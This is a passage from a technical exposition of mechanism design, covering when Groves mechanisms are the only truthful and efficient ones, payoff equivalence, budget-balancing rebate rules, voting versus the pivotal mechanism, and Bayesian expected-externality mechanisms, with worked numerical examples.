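Suppose i values an item at either 2 or 10, and a rival values it at 5. If i pays only when winning, any price from 2 to 10 makes truthful reporting optimal. With a value of 10, i is willing to pay the price, and with a value of 2, i would not gain by reporting 10. But only a price of 5 belongs to a Groves mechanism. At a price of 8, for example, i's transfer minus the rival's value from the decision is −8 when i wins and −5 when i loses. This extra term depends on i's report, which a Groves mechanism does not allow.

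The price can vary because i has no possible values near 5 to restrict it. If i might also value the item at 6, the price can't exceed 6, or i would prefer not to win at that value. If i might value it at 4, the price can't be below 4. Possible values closer to 5 narrow the range further, and if i's value could be anywhere in an interval around 5, the price must be 5.

Values that come in steps have the same effect on a smaller scale. If all bidders value a painting at a whole number and the auctioneer breaks ties by lot, a sole highest bidder could pay a little more than the second-highest bid. The Brown University lecture notes *uniqueness of the vcg mechanism* list 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as possible extra amounts. Holmström also gave an example in which uniqueness fails on a domain that is not smoothly connected.

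Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025) characterize all truthful and efficient mechanisms on such domains in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*. They divide i's domain into connected pieces. Holmström's theorem applies within each piece, so the mechanism has the Groves form there, but the extra term may differ between pieces. In the two-value auction, the pieces are the single points 2 and 10.

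Such gaps are common in practice. An auctioneer may know that a developer will bid over $10 million for rights in either San Francisco or New York, but not both, without knowing which city. Or the auctioneer may know that anyone who bids on a package will bid at least $5 million.

The designer can use this knowledge to raise more money without giving up efficiency. In an example by Prasad and colleagues, bidder 1 offers 5 for item A, bidder 2 offers 3 for item B, and bidder 3 offers 1 for item A. The auctioneer knows that bidder 1 wants only one of the two items and values it at 4 or more. In the efficient allocation, bidder 1 gets A and bidder 2 gets B.

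| Rule | What the auctioneer compares the others' value of 3 with | Price for bidder 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal mechanism | 4, the others' best total without bidder 1 | 1 |
| Weakest-type mechanism | 5, the smallest total that any valuation in bidder 1's domain gives | 2 |
| Separate term for each piece | 7, the smallest total among valuations that want A | 4 |

Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry introduced the weakest-type mechanism. On a connected domain, it collects at least as much as any other truthful and efficient mechanism in which nobody pays more than their reported value. Here the domain has two pieces, and the auctioneer can charge 4 for whichever item bidder 1 wants. Bidder 1 gains nothing by asking for the other item and cannot bid below 4. If bidder 1's value could be anything from zero up, the pieces would meet at zero and the price could not exceed 1.

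The designer can't always set each piece's price separately, because a participant in one piece may pretend to belong to another. Suppose bidder 1 might value A at 4 and B at 5. Giving bidder 1 A is efficient, since the total value is 7, against 6 if bidder 1 gets B and bidder 3 gets A. But if both items cost 4, bidder 1 would gain 1 from B and nothing from A, and would claim to want B. The price of A must therefore fall to 3. In general, the designer finds the highest prices that keep reports truthful by solving a shortest-path problem on a network with a starting node and one node for each piece.

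The extra revenue depends on the designer being right about the domain. If bidder 1 in fact valued A at 3, bidder 1 would refuse to pay 4, and A would go to bidder 3, who values it at 1. Under the pivotal mechanism, bidder 1 would have bought A for 1.

Groves mechanisms can be the only truthful and efficient ones even when the set of possible reports has a gap. Suppose only the bidders know whether an item is good or bad, and all their values lie close to a high figure if it is good and close to a low figure if it is bad. The set of all possible reports then has two separate pieces. But once the others have reported, only one of the two ranges remains possible for bidder i, and that range has no gap. Prasad and colleagues point out that this is enough for uniqueness.

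### Valuations with corners

Uniqueness can fail even without a gap, because step 2 of Holmström's argument requires i's value for the chosen decision to have a slope. Carbajal and Ely (2012), in *Mechanism Design Without Revenue Equivalence*, describe a planner choosing where to put a public facility in a square city with two residents. Each resident's cost of reaching it is proportional to the distance. A single street is enough to show how uniqueness fails.

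A lives 300 metres from the start of the street, B lives 800 metres from it, and each metre of travel costs 1. A bus stop anywhere between their houses gives the same total travel cost of 500, so all these locations are efficient. Suppose the planner asks for both addresses, puts the stop at the one nearer the start of the street, and neither pays nor charges anyone. The stop is then at A's front door, so A can't do better. If B reports an address beyond 300 metres, nothing changes, and if B reports one below 300 metres, the stop moves further away from B. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy for both.

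This is not a Groves mechanism, because A's transfer is always zero. In a Groves mechanism, the transfer would include minus B's travel cost, which is 500 when A lives at 300 and zero when A lives at 800, so it would differ by 500 between the two cases.

The explanation is that A's value for a stop at A's door has a corner, since the stop would be worth 1 less if A lived one metre away in either direction. As A's address moves from the start of the street towards B's house, the stop moves with it, so the value of the chosen decision is always at its corner. Truthfulness therefore doesn't fix the rate at which A's transfer changes with A's address. It only limits that rate to 1 per metre in either direction. If somebody living at the very start of the street neither pays nor receives anything, A at 300 could pay or receive any amount up to 300, and truth would still be a dominant strategy.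 The Groves transfer, a payment of 300 to A, is at one end of this range.

If the planner puts the stop halfway between the two houses, only Groves mechanisms are truthful, because each resident's travel cost changes at a definite rate when the stop is away from both doors. So whether Groves mechanisms are the only truthful and efficient ones can depend on which of several equally good decisions the planner picks, even when the domain stays the same.

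Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for Groves mechanisms to be the only truthful and efficient ones. It applies when a finite list of numbers describes each valuation, these numbers range over an open and connected set, and values change at a bounded rate as the numbers change. The condition is that wherever the group's greatest total value changes smoothly with i's numbers, i's value for the efficient decision changes at the same rate whichever side we approach from.

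Yoon's proof, which extends the result to repeated decisions, shows why only some corners matter. The greatest total is at least the total from any fixed decision, and equals it where that decision is efficient. If the greatest total is smooth there, the fixed decision's value can have a corner that points up, like the value of the stop at A's door, but not one that points down. Carbajal's condition rules out upward corners, so the two slopes must agree and step 2 works again.

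According to Carbajal and Ely, the problem also disappears when there are finitely many decisions. With three possible sites for the bus stop, the chosen site stays the same while A's address moves, so the two coincide at one point at most. Corners cause trouble only when the decision can move with them. This can also arise in practice, because people who dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain have a corner in their valuation at whatever they regard as normal, and the efficient decision may be exactly that point for many different people.

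### Payoff equivalence

The uniqueness theorem also has a consequence for payoffs. An honest participant i in a Groves mechanism gets the greatest total value for the group plus h_i. If only Groves mechanisms are truthful and efficient, then i's payoffs in any two of them differ only by an amount that i's own valuation does not affect. Economists call this payoff equivalence, or revenue equivalence when the focus is on payments.

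Suppose that bidders may value a painting at any amount from zero up, and that a truthful auction always gives it to the bidder who values it most. If a bidder with a value of zero neither pays nor receives anything, the winner must pay the second-highest value. The price would be the same however the auctioneer described the rules and however many rounds the sale took.

The principle also applies to decision rules that are not efficient. Step 2 of Holmström's argument used only truthfulness, so on a smoothly connected domain any decision rule fixes the slope of each payoff. The transfers that make reporting truthful under that rule can then differ only by amounts that i's report does not affect. Carbajal showed that his condition is also necessary and sufficient for payoff equivalence when the rule maximises a weighted sum of the valuations plus a fixed bonus for each decision.

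Under certain assumptions about the domain, every efficient Bayesian truthful mechanism also gives participants the same payoffs on average as some Groves mechanism, a result Yoon credits to Williams (1999) and Krishna and Perry (2000). In Vickrey's three-bidder Dutch auction, for example, the bidder with a value of 90 accepts a price of 60. In a second-price auction, the same bidder wins when both rivals have values below 90 and pays the higher of their values, which is 60 on average. The bidder has the same chance of winning in both auctions, so the average payoff is also the same. An impossibility result about trade between a buyer and a seller relies on the same principle.

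Carbajal and Ely show that where corners break the equivalence, the decision rule still limits how far payoffs can differ. The limit is the gap between the two one-sided slopes, added up along the path from one valuation to another. For the bus stop, A's value has a slope of +1 per metre on one side of the corner and −1 on the other, so the gap is 2 per metre. Over 300 metres this allows a difference of 600, exactly the difference between paying 300 and receiving 300.

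Uniqueness also simplifies the search for mechanisms with further good properties. On a smoothly connected domain, for example, a designer who wants transfers that add up to zero only has to check whether some choice of the functions h_i achieves this. Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026) used Holmström's theorem in this way in *Endogenous shareholding auctions*. In their model, a producer decides how many identical units to make after seeing the bids, each bidder wants one unit, and each further unit costs at least as much as the last. They also require that no bidder prefer another bidder's outcome, so by the theorem they only had to examine the Groves mechanisms that meet this requirement. Among those in which everybody takes part willingly, some return part of the producer's profit to the bidders, in shares that the bids determine. Fixing the shares in advance would destroy truthfulness unless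 the bidders' shares were zero. A profit-seeking producer would still do best with the pivotal mechanism.

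## Can the payments add up to zero?

Building the path is worth 20 to the three neighbours together, but A also pays a charge of 30 under the pivotal mechanism. If this money leaves the group, the neighbours are 10 worse off in total than they would be without the path.

Sharing the 30 equally or according to reported losses would reward exaggeration. With equal shares, if B reports −39 instead of −20, the total is +1, so the neighbours still build, but A's charge rises to 49 and B's share rises from 10 to about 16. B has no reason to exaggerate if B's rebate depends only on what A and C report, which makes the rebate part of the extra term h_B.

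Suppose the designer promises B a rebate of 5 whenever A reports +50 and C reports −10. B would also get it after reporting +20. The total would then be 60 and no single report would change the decision, so nobody would pay a charge and the 5 would have to come from outside the group. Rebates to C and A have the same problem, since C could have reported +30 and A could have reported zero. The designer could fund the rebates by charging neighbours who don't change the decision, but those neighbours would do better to stay out. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) proves the general result that, when participants may have any valuations, a truthful and efficient mechanism cannot return any of the pivotal payments without sometimes needing outside money or leaving someone worse off for taking part.

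### Why the transfers do not cancel

Even a designer who is free to charge anyone any amount usually cannot make the transfers add up to zero. Write W(r) for the greatest total reported value. Participant i's Groves transfer is W(r), minus i's own reported value for the decision, plus h_i. Over all n participants, the reported values add up to W(r), so

Σ t_i = n·W(r) − W(r) + Σ h_i(r_−i) = (n − 1)·W(r) + Σ h_i(r_−i)

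With no h terms, the payments to the neighbours total 2 × 20 = 40, the designer's cost from before. The budget balances only if the h terms cancel (n − 1)·W(r) for every set of reports. Since h_i doesn't depend on i's report, W must be a sum of n functions, each independent of a different participant's report.

For the payments to add up to zero with two participants, W would have to be a function of the first report plus a function of the second. Suppose that a project is worth either −1 or 2 to each participant, net of cost. W is 4 if both have the value 2, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If W were a sum of two such functions, its total over the cases "both 2" and "both −1" would equal its total over the two mixed cases, because each pair of cases includes each participant's two possible reports once. But the first total is 4 and the second is 2, so no Groves mechanism makes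 the payments add up to zero in all four cases.

A non-Groves mechanism does balance in this example. The two participants vote, they go ahead if at least one votes in favour, and there are no payments. This is efficient because a gain of 2 always outweighs a loss of 1, and truthful because nobody gains by voting against their own interest. It works only because the domain has a gap between −1 and 2. If each value could be anything from −1 to 2, only Groves mechanisms would be truthful and efficient, by the uniqueness theorem. The four cases above would still be possible, so no truthful and efficient mechanism could balance.

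The test also works for larger groups. Each participant has two possible valuations, and we add up W over every combination, with a plus sign if an even number of participants have the lower valuation and a minus sign if an odd number do. If W could be split, each part would appear equally often with each sign, so the sum would be zero. With three participants and the same values of −1 and 2, the sum is 6 − (3 + 3 + 3) + (0 + 0 + 0) − 0 = −3, so the payments again cannot always add up to zero.

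### Laffont and Maskin's condition

The decision may also be a quantity K, such as the size of a park, with a number θ_i describing each participant's taste. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, found an exact condition for balance when everything varies smoothly. Raising θ_i a little changes the quantity by ∂d/∂θ_i, and each extra unit is worth ∂v_i/∂K to i. For truth to be the best report, i's transfer must fall by the product of the two. If the transfers always add up to zero, then differentiating their sum once with respect to every θ must also give zero. A balanced mechanism therefore exists exactly when

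Σ_i ∂^(n−1)/∂θ_−i [ ∂v_i/∂K · ∂d/∂θ_i ] = 0

where ∂^(n−1)/∂θ_−i means differentiating once with respect to each θ except θ_i. This is the plus-and-minus test for very small changes, and a designer can apply it without working out any transfers.

With two participants, the condition fails whenever each of them can always shift the quantity a little by changing their report. With three or more, Groves and Loeb had already found a family that satisfies it:

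v_i(K) = θ_i K − K²/2

The total is (Σθ)K − nK²/2, so the efficient quantity is the average of the θs and W = (Σθ)²/2n. Expanding the square gives only terms with one or two of the θs, such as θ_1² and θ_1θ_2. With three participants, each term omits at least one person's θ, so the designer can place it in that person's h. With two participants, the term θ_1θ_2 contains both θs, so the designer can't place it in either person's h.

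These valuations describe people who each have an ideal quantity θ_i and lose half the square of their distance from it. Suppose that three housemates share a thermostat and their ideal temperatures are 18, 21 and 24 degrees. The efficient setting is the average, 21. One balanced Groves mechanism gives each housemate the transfer

t_i = (a² + b² − 4ab)/18

where a and b are the differences between i's ideal and the other two. The housemate in the middle receives (9 + 9 + 36)/18 = 3, and the other two each pay 1.5. If the first housemate claimed an ideal of 15, the setting would fall to 20. This would cut the housemate's loss from 4.5 to 2, but raise the payment from 1.5 to 5.5.

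Few other valuations allow balance. Laffont and Maskin show that it fails for several similar families, including θ_i K − K³/3 and θ_i log K − K. They conjectured that the quadratic family is the only one that allows it, apart from trivial cases such as those where everybody agrees on the best quantity. *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism* (Walker, 1980) shows that in a broad class of problems, any truthful mechanism misses the best attainable outcome for virtually every combination of valuations, counting lost money as part of the outcome. All these results require truth to be a dominant strategy. Balance becomes possible if truth only has to be best on average.

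### Rebates in auctions

Cavallo's negative result assumes that participants may have any valuations. In an auction, the designer knows more about them. A bidder for a painting wants to own it and does not care which rival gets it otherwise, so no bidder can eliminate the competition among rivals by changing their own report. Whatever bidder i bids, the price will be at least the second-highest of the other bids. The auctioneer can therefore give each bidder i 1/n of that amount without running a deficit.

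With bids of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the highest bidder wins and pays 8. For the top two bidders, the second-highest bid among the others is 6, so each gets a rebate of 6/5 = 1.2. For the other three it is 8, so each gets 1.6. The rebates add up to 7.2, so the bidders as a group lose 0.8. With n bidders, this loss is 2/n times the gap between the second- and third-highest bids. The auctioneer never needs outside money because no rebate can exceed 1/n of the price.

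Martin Bailey had proposed a similar rebate in 1997, equal to 1/n of what the pivotal mechanism would have collected without the participant. The two rules give the same rebates for a single item but can differ for the neighbours' path. If the reports were +50, +20 and −10, nobody would pay a charge. Without A, however, B would have paid 10, and without B, A would have paid 10. Bailey's rule would therefore give A and B 3.33 each, which the designer would have to fund. Cavallo's rule avoids such deficits by basing each rebate on the smallest amount the mechanism could have collected, over all possible reports by that participant.

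The gains from rebates can be large when several items are for sale. In Cavallo's example with two items and three bidders, the efficient allocation is worth 13, but the bidders pay 11 and keep 2. The rebates return 9.67 of the 11.

Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, and Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, independently found rules that return more than Cavallo's in some cases and have the smallest possible loss in the worst case. These rules disprove Cavallo's further claim that no other rule that treats all bidders alike and meets the same conditions could ever return more.

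With four bidders, Cavallo's rule loses the largest share of the price when two people bid 1 and the others bid 0. The two who bid 0 each get a rebate of 1/4, so half of the price is lost. Raising the rebate above 1/4 of the second-highest other bid would help here, but would cause a deficit when everybody bids the same. The solution is to raise the fraction to 2/7 and subtract 1/7 of the third-highest other bid.

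| Bids | Price | Cavallo's rebates | Worst-case optimal rebates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/7 |

The subtraction lowers the rebates when there are many high bids, which allows a larger rebate when there are only two. Checking these three cases is enough, because the price and the rebates for any other set of bids are weighted sums of the amounts in these cases.

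For n bidders and one item, the smallest possible worst-case loss, as a share of the price, is

(n − 1) / (2^(n−1) − 1)

The rule with the best worst case loses at most 3/7 of the payments with four bidders, 4/15 with five and about 1.8% with ten. Cavallo's rule can lose 20% with ten bidders. But the worst-case rule does not always return more. For bids of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, it returns 6.93, while Cavallo's returns 7.2. If bidders' values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Cavallo's rule loses less on average with four to six bidders, and the worst-case rule loses less with eight or more. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to look for rules that return as much as possible on average without ever causing a deficit.

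Guo and Conitzer compare the lost money with the auction's revenue, while Moulin compares it with the value of the items to the winners. Moulin argues that revenue is a poor measure because it can be tiny even when the auction creates a lot of value. With a single item, both measures give the same rebates. With several identical items, they differ if the rule may leave some people worse off than if they had stayed out. If six people compete for five items, for example, the ordinary pivotal mechanism can lose the entire value, and no rule that leaves everyone willing to take part has a better worst case. A rule that may leave some people worse off can limit the loss to 1/19 of the value.

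Moulin also mentions a way to lose no money. The designer gives one person an item outright, auctions the rest among the others, and pays the proceeds to that person. That person's bid doesn't affect the auction, so truthful reporting remains best for everyone. But the person may not value the item. With p items, the worst-case loss is 1/p of the total value. For large groups with enough items, this is smaller than the loss under the best efficient rule.

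### Rebates for shared projects

For projects like the path, the designer can return money only by charging some people who do not change the decision. If the designer can compel people to take part, the remaining question is how much of the total value the group is guaranteed to keep.

Guo (2026) proves in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* that this share tends to 1 as the group grows, with truthful reporting, efficient decisions and no deficit. The question had been open since 2012, and the best earlier guarantee for arbitrary valuations tended to one half. For three people, the best possible guarantee is two thirds. Researchers know the exact optimum only for groups of up to five.

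The designer would like to return all the money, but the ideal extra term for each person depends on the shortfall, the amount by which the total reported value falls short of the project's cost. Calculating it needs the person's own report. Guo's mechanism therefore works in four steps:

1. For each person, estimate the shortfall by replacing the missing report with one drawn at random from the other reports, and average over all the possible draws.
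2. The error in this estimate is a known function of the unknown total, so estimate the error in the same way and correct for it.
3. Estimate the error that remains, and repeat for m rounds. The final error is at most the average report divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, apart from a part that shrinks as the group grows.
4. Add a small charge, based on the other people's reports, that is large enough to cover any deficit that the error could cause.

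The sum in step 3 grows without limit, but very slowly, so the guarantee is informative only for groups of thousands of people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first proof, which Guo then reworked.

This measure can also make the loss look small, because it compares the lost money with the full value of the project, or with the cost saved if the project does not go ahead. The neighbours value the path at 110 in total, so A's charge of 30 counts as a loss of 27%, even though it is larger than the net gain of 20. When the total value barely exceeds the cost, a group can keep nearly all of the value by this measure and still be worse off than without the project.

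*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) instead balances the budget by leaving participants unsure which of several payment rules will apply. For example, A could pay its 30 to either B or C, without any of the neighbours knowing which. If B always assumes the worst, B expects to receive nothing and so gains nothing by exaggerating A's charge. B then does best by reporting truthfully, and all the money stays in the group. But this works only if participants are extremely pessimistic. If B thought there was an even chance of getting the money, reporting −39 would raise B's expected payment from 15 to 24.5.

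### Asking only some of the people

Another solution is to ignore one person's report and give that person the others' payments. Drexl and Kleiner describe this "sampling Groves" approach in *Why Voting?* and credit it to Laffont and Maskin. If the neighbours leave C out, A and B choose the path, and A pays C the 20 that B loses. If they leave B out, A pays B 10. In both cases the group gains the full 20. If they leave A out, B and C reject the path and the group gains nothing. Leaving out one person at random gives an average gain of 13.3, compared with a loss of 10 when the pivotal payment goes to waste.

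Green and Laffont studied the same idea on the scale of a country. A government runs the simplest Groves mechanism on a random sample of n people from a population of N, and goes ahead with a project if the sample's reported valuations add up to a positive number. They pessimistically assumed that the payments to the sample are a complete loss, although in practice other citizens would fund them through taxes.

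Total payments grow roughly with the square of the sample size n, because each person in the sample is paid the sum of the others' reported values. A larger sample also makes a wrong decision less likely, and a wrong decision affects the whole population of N people. The extra benefit from sampling one more person is proportional to N/n², and the extra cost is proportional to n. Setting the two equal gives a best sample size that grows with the cube root of the population.

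In the calculations, individual values have a standard deviation of 1, and the government's initial guess about the average value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Population | Best sample | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 | 0.013 |
| 1 million | 238 | 0.031 |
| 100 million | 1,300 | 0.038 |

A government that knew the average value exactly would gain about 0.040 per person, so the largest population gets about 95% of the possible benefit. Sampling is much less useful when the government already has a good idea of the answer. For example, if it expects an average value of +0.1 instead of 0, the best choice for a population of one million is to ask nobody and go ahead, and for ten million it is to ask 373 people.

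### Lost payments in large groups

Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock argued in 1976 that the waste hardly matters in large groups, because the total payments in the pivotal mechanism become tiny. This is right when the average value is clearly positive or negative. Suppose values are spread evenly between −2 and +4. With 100 people, the total will be about 100, give or take 17, so one person's report will almost never change the decision. Drexl and Kleiner prove that the expected total payment tends to zero in such cases as the group grows.

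When the average value is zero, the waste does not become negligible as the group grows. If individual values have a standard deviation of σ, the total value in a large group of n participants is approximately normal with a standard deviation of σ√n, and the expected gain from always choosing correctly is about 0.40σ√n. A participant with value v pays the size of the others' total when that total lies between −v and 0. The expected payment is about v²/2 times the probability density of the others' total near zero, which is 0.40/(σ√n). Across all n participants, expected payments add up to about 0.20σ√n, half of the expected gain. As the group grows, the payment and the gain per person shrink at the same rate.

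### When voting does better

Majority voting wastes no money, but it ignores how strongly people feel. In the same large group, it keeps a share of the possible gain equal to the average absolute value of people's valuations divided by σ. If valuations are spread evenly between −3 and +3, this share is 1.5/1.73, or 87%, compared with 50% for the pivotal mechanism.

Drexl and Kleiner show that voting can also leave small groups better off than the pivotal mechanism does. In their example, two people have independent values spread evenly between −3 and +3. Always making the efficient decision without payments would give an expected total of 1. The pivotal mechanism gives 1/2 after its payments, and going ahead only if both are in favour gives 3/4. In the neighbours example, too, the majority vote against the path leaves the group with a total of zero, 10 more than under the pivotal mechanism.

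The general result covers yes-or-no decisions and truthful mechanisms that treat everybody alike, never need outside money, and leave nobody better off by abstaining. With such a mechanism, the designer cannot return any money, for the same reason that B could not get a rebate. Among these mechanisms, a vote with a suitable threshold has the highest expected welfare if people's values are independent draws from a distribution with an increasing hazard rate, which roughly means that extreme values are not too common. Uniform and normal distributions satisfy this condition.

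With the others' reports fixed, a truthful mechanism sets a cutoff for participant i, and the project goes ahead if i's value is above it. If the cutoff is a positive number c, i must pay c when the project goes ahead. Raising the cutoff towards the efficient level prevents some bad projects, but also makes i pay more whenever i's value is above it. At one end of the range of cutoffs, the project goes ahead whenever i is in favour, and at the other, i's report makes no difference. When extreme values are rare, any cutoff between the two ends is worse than one of the ends. There are no payments at either end, so the mechanism is a vote.

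The best threshold depends on how much supporters gain and opponents lose on average. If supporters gain 1 and opponents lose 3, the project should need three quarters of the votes, because expected gains and losses are equal at that point.

Drexl and Kleiner also prove that, whatever the valuations, at least half of the group does at least as well under simple majority voting as under any of the other mechanisms. This may help explain why groups choose to vote. It does not show that voting creates more value, because the remaining members may lose far more than the majority gains.

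The result depends on treating everyone alike. With four people in the same example, the best vote gives an expected total of 36/32, but leaving one person out of the decision and giving them the others' payments gives 39/32. Picking that person at random makes the procedure fair in advance, although two people with the same value may end up with very different payoffs. The condition about abstaining seems to matter less, since voting was often still best without it in Drexl and Kleiner's numerical tests.

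The pivotal mechanism does better than voting when a few people care far more than everyone else. Suppose 95% of a large group have values of +1 or −1 and the other 5% have values of +20 or −20, with each sign equally likely. The average size of a value is 1.95 and the standard deviation is about 4.6, so voting keeps 43% of the possible gain, while the pivotal mechanism keeps about half. This fits Drexl and Kleiner's finding that the pivotal mechanism is optimal for independent values with a decreasing hazard rate, which means extreme values are relatively common.

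The pivotal mechanism can also do better than voting when the designer does not know which side feels more strongly. Suppose that about half of a city will support a new road in any case, but either the supporters or the opponents may turn out to care much more. The number of votes for the road will be about the same in both cases, so no voting threshold can distinguish them. The pivotal mechanism can, and its payments almost vanish when the city is large because the average value is clearly positive in one case and clearly negative in the other.

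## Does a weaker form of truthfulness balance the budget?

The neighbours cannot share out A's pivotal charge because B and C could raise it by exaggerating. If A's charge depended only on A's own report, the others could receive the money without affecting what they report. The designer can arrange this by charging A the average pivotal payment that A's report would lead to, given the likely valuations of B and C. The mechanism is then Bayesian truthful, but truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy.

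Tideman and Plassmann credit the idea to Kenneth Arrow and, separately, to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, who all published it in 1979. Economists call it the expected externality mechanism because each participant faces the average effect of their report on everyone else.

### The expected externality mechanism

d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, start from the simplest Groves mechanism, which pays i the others' total value for the decision. They replace this total with its average. Let g_i(r_i) be the value that the others can expect to get, in total, if i reports r_i and they report honestly:

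g_i(r_i) = E[ Σ_{j≠i} v_j(d*(r_i, v_−i)) ]

Here E means the average over the others' possible valuations, weighted by their probabilities. Participant i receives g_i(r_i), and the others fund it in equal parts, so that

t_i(r) = g_i(r_i) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} g_j(r_j)

The transfers add up to zero for every set of reports, because each g_i goes to one person and the other n − 1 people each pay 1/(n − 1) of it.

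The proof of truthfulness assumes that the others are honest.

1. Participant i's report does not affect the second part of the transfer, so i can ignore it.
2. What remains of i's average payoff is the average of v_i(d) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(d), where d = d*(r_i, v_−i). This is the group's average total value.
3. For each possible v_−i, an honest report leads to the decision with the greatest total. It therefore also gives the greatest average.

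In the earlier two-person project, suppose that the two values are independent and each is equally likely to be −1 or 2. If a participant reports 2, the project always goes ahead, and the other's average gain, which is the expected term, is 0.5. If a participant reports −1, the project goes ahead only when the other's value is 2, so the expected term is 1. The transfers cancel when the reports match, and otherwise the participant who reported 2 pays the other 0.5.

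Honesty gives each participant a higher average payoff, before funding the other's term. A participant with a value of 2 gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 by being honest and 1 + 1 = 2 by reporting −1. A participant with a value of −1 gets −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 by being honest and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 by reporting 2. An honest participant can still lose, since one with a value of −1 ends up at −0.5 after funding the other's term if the other's value is 2.

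The payment of 0.5 is an average pivotal payment. In the pivotal mechanism, a person who reports 2 pays 1 if the other reports −1 and nothing otherwise. A person who reports −1 never changes the decision and so never pays. More generally, g_i(r_i) is a fixed number minus i's average pivotal payment, so the mechanism in effect collects each person's average pivotal payment and divides it among the others.

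The expected externality mechanism balances the budget even when each value can be anything from −1 to 2, a case in which no truthful and efficient mechanism does. With values spread evenly over that range, a participant who reports r pays the other r²/6, or 1/6 if r is above 1. Raising a report from r by a small amount ε makes the project more likely by ε/3, which is worth vε/3 to a participant with value v, and raises the payment by rε/3. The two amounts are equal when r = v. The project's expected gain is 1.15, of which the pivotal mechanism would lose 0.19 in payments.

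d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, identify exactly how the weaker standard creates this room. Unlike in a Groves mechanism, the extra term may depend on i's report, as long as its average over the others' valuations does not. With smooth valuations and independent beliefs, the efficient and Bayesian truthful mechanisms are precisely those that meet this condition. The balanced ones differ from the formula above only by side payments that add up to zero and whose average no participant can influence.

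### What people have to believe

Suppose a participant with a value of 2 learns that the other's value is also 2. The project will go ahead whether they report 2 or −1, so they get 2 + 1 = 3 by reporting −1 and only 2.5 by reporting honestly. The lie saves the payment of 0.5. In a Groves mechanism, nobody can gain from such knowledge. Here, a participant with a value of 2 would pay up to 0.25 to learn the other's value before reporting, since half the time it would save them 0.5.

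A participant can expect to gain from lying without being certain of the other's value. If the participant thinks that the other has a value of 2 with probability p, reporting honestly gives an expected payoff of 2.5 and reporting −1 gives 2p + 1, so lying is better when p is above three quarters. If both have a value of 2 and both put p above three quarters, they both report −1 and lose a project worth 4 in total.

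Participants must also expect each other to be honest, not just hold correct beliefs about values. Someone who expects the other participant to report 2 regardless of their value also does better by reporting −1. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that requiring truth to be best only on average doesn't help the designer if this must hold whatever strategies the others follow. Truth must then be a dominant strategy, because the others could each send the same report whatever their value.

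The designer must also know the beliefs, which Tideman and Plassmann call the mechanism's major shortcoming. Independence means that participants can learn nothing about others' valuations from their own. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet themselves call this condition "very restrictive" because it makes everyone's beliefs public knowledge. They suggest that it could hold if valuations came from a random process with known probabilities. Participants might also agree on a class of plausible beliefs after some preliminary research and have the designer reject reports outside it.

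The designer needs less information when the group is large. If each voter has a tiny chance of changing the result, the average pivotal payment is proportional to the square of the reported value. Tideman and Plassmann describe a version by Goeree and Zhang in which the designer needs only the number of voters and the standard deviation of their values. In quadratic voting, which Lalley and Weyl analysed, the designer needs neither. Voters buy any number of votes, pay the square of that number, and receive an equal share of what the others pay. If they agree on the chance that one more vote will matter, they all buy votes in proportion to their valuations, rather than equal to them, and the side with the greater total value wins. This still assumes shared beliefs, but the designer no longer has to know them.

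### When one person's value is a clue to another's

Independence fails whenever something affects everybody's value in the same direction. Suppose the two participants' values match 80% of the time. A participant with a value of 2 now thinks the other's value is 2 with probability 0.8, which is above the three-quarters threshold, and reports −1.

Recalculating the expected terms does not solve the problem. With the new probabilities, the term is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 for a report of 2 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for a report of −1. A person with a value of −1 then gets −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 by reporting honestly and −1 + 1.4 = 0.4 by reporting 2. Lying gives more because the designer pays 1.4 on the assumption that anyone who reports 2 is optimistic about the other's value, and a person with a value of −1 is not.

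Telling the truth is best again if the person who reports 2 pays 0.4 instead of 0.5 when the reports differ. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that a balanced, efficient and Bayesian truthful mechanism exists for a much larger class of beliefs than the independent ones, provided that each participant has finitely many possible valuations. Their condition on beliefs excludes cases in which each participant could distort the frequencies of the reports in the same way by some pattern of lying. In those cases the designer could not tell who was lying, and could not fine everybody at once without unbalancing the budget. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet later continued this work on correlated beliefs with Jacques Crémer.

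Correlation can even help the designer. In 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed how to use it to make participants reveal their valuations without leaving them any gain from their private information. The designer attaches a bet on the other person's report to each person's report. For example, a person who reports 2 could win 1 if the other also reports 2 and lose 4 if not. If the two valuations match with 80% probability, an honest person breaks even on average, while a person with a value of −1 who reports 2 loses an average of 3. By raising the stakes, the designer can make any lie as expensive as necessary.

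Such bets depend heavily on the exact probabilities. If the true chance of a match is 70%, an honest person with a value of 2 loses 0.5 on average on the same bet. If the chance is only 51%, a liar loses almost nothing on average on a bet of similar size, so the stakes must be very large. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) calls these mechanisms "highly nonrobust". Kosenok and Severinov found conditions under which a Bayesian mechanism can also balance the budget and leave everyone willing to take part. According to Hellwig, their conditions fail if a shared shock determines the distribution of values and each person's value is drawn independently from that distribution.

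### The case for dominant strategies

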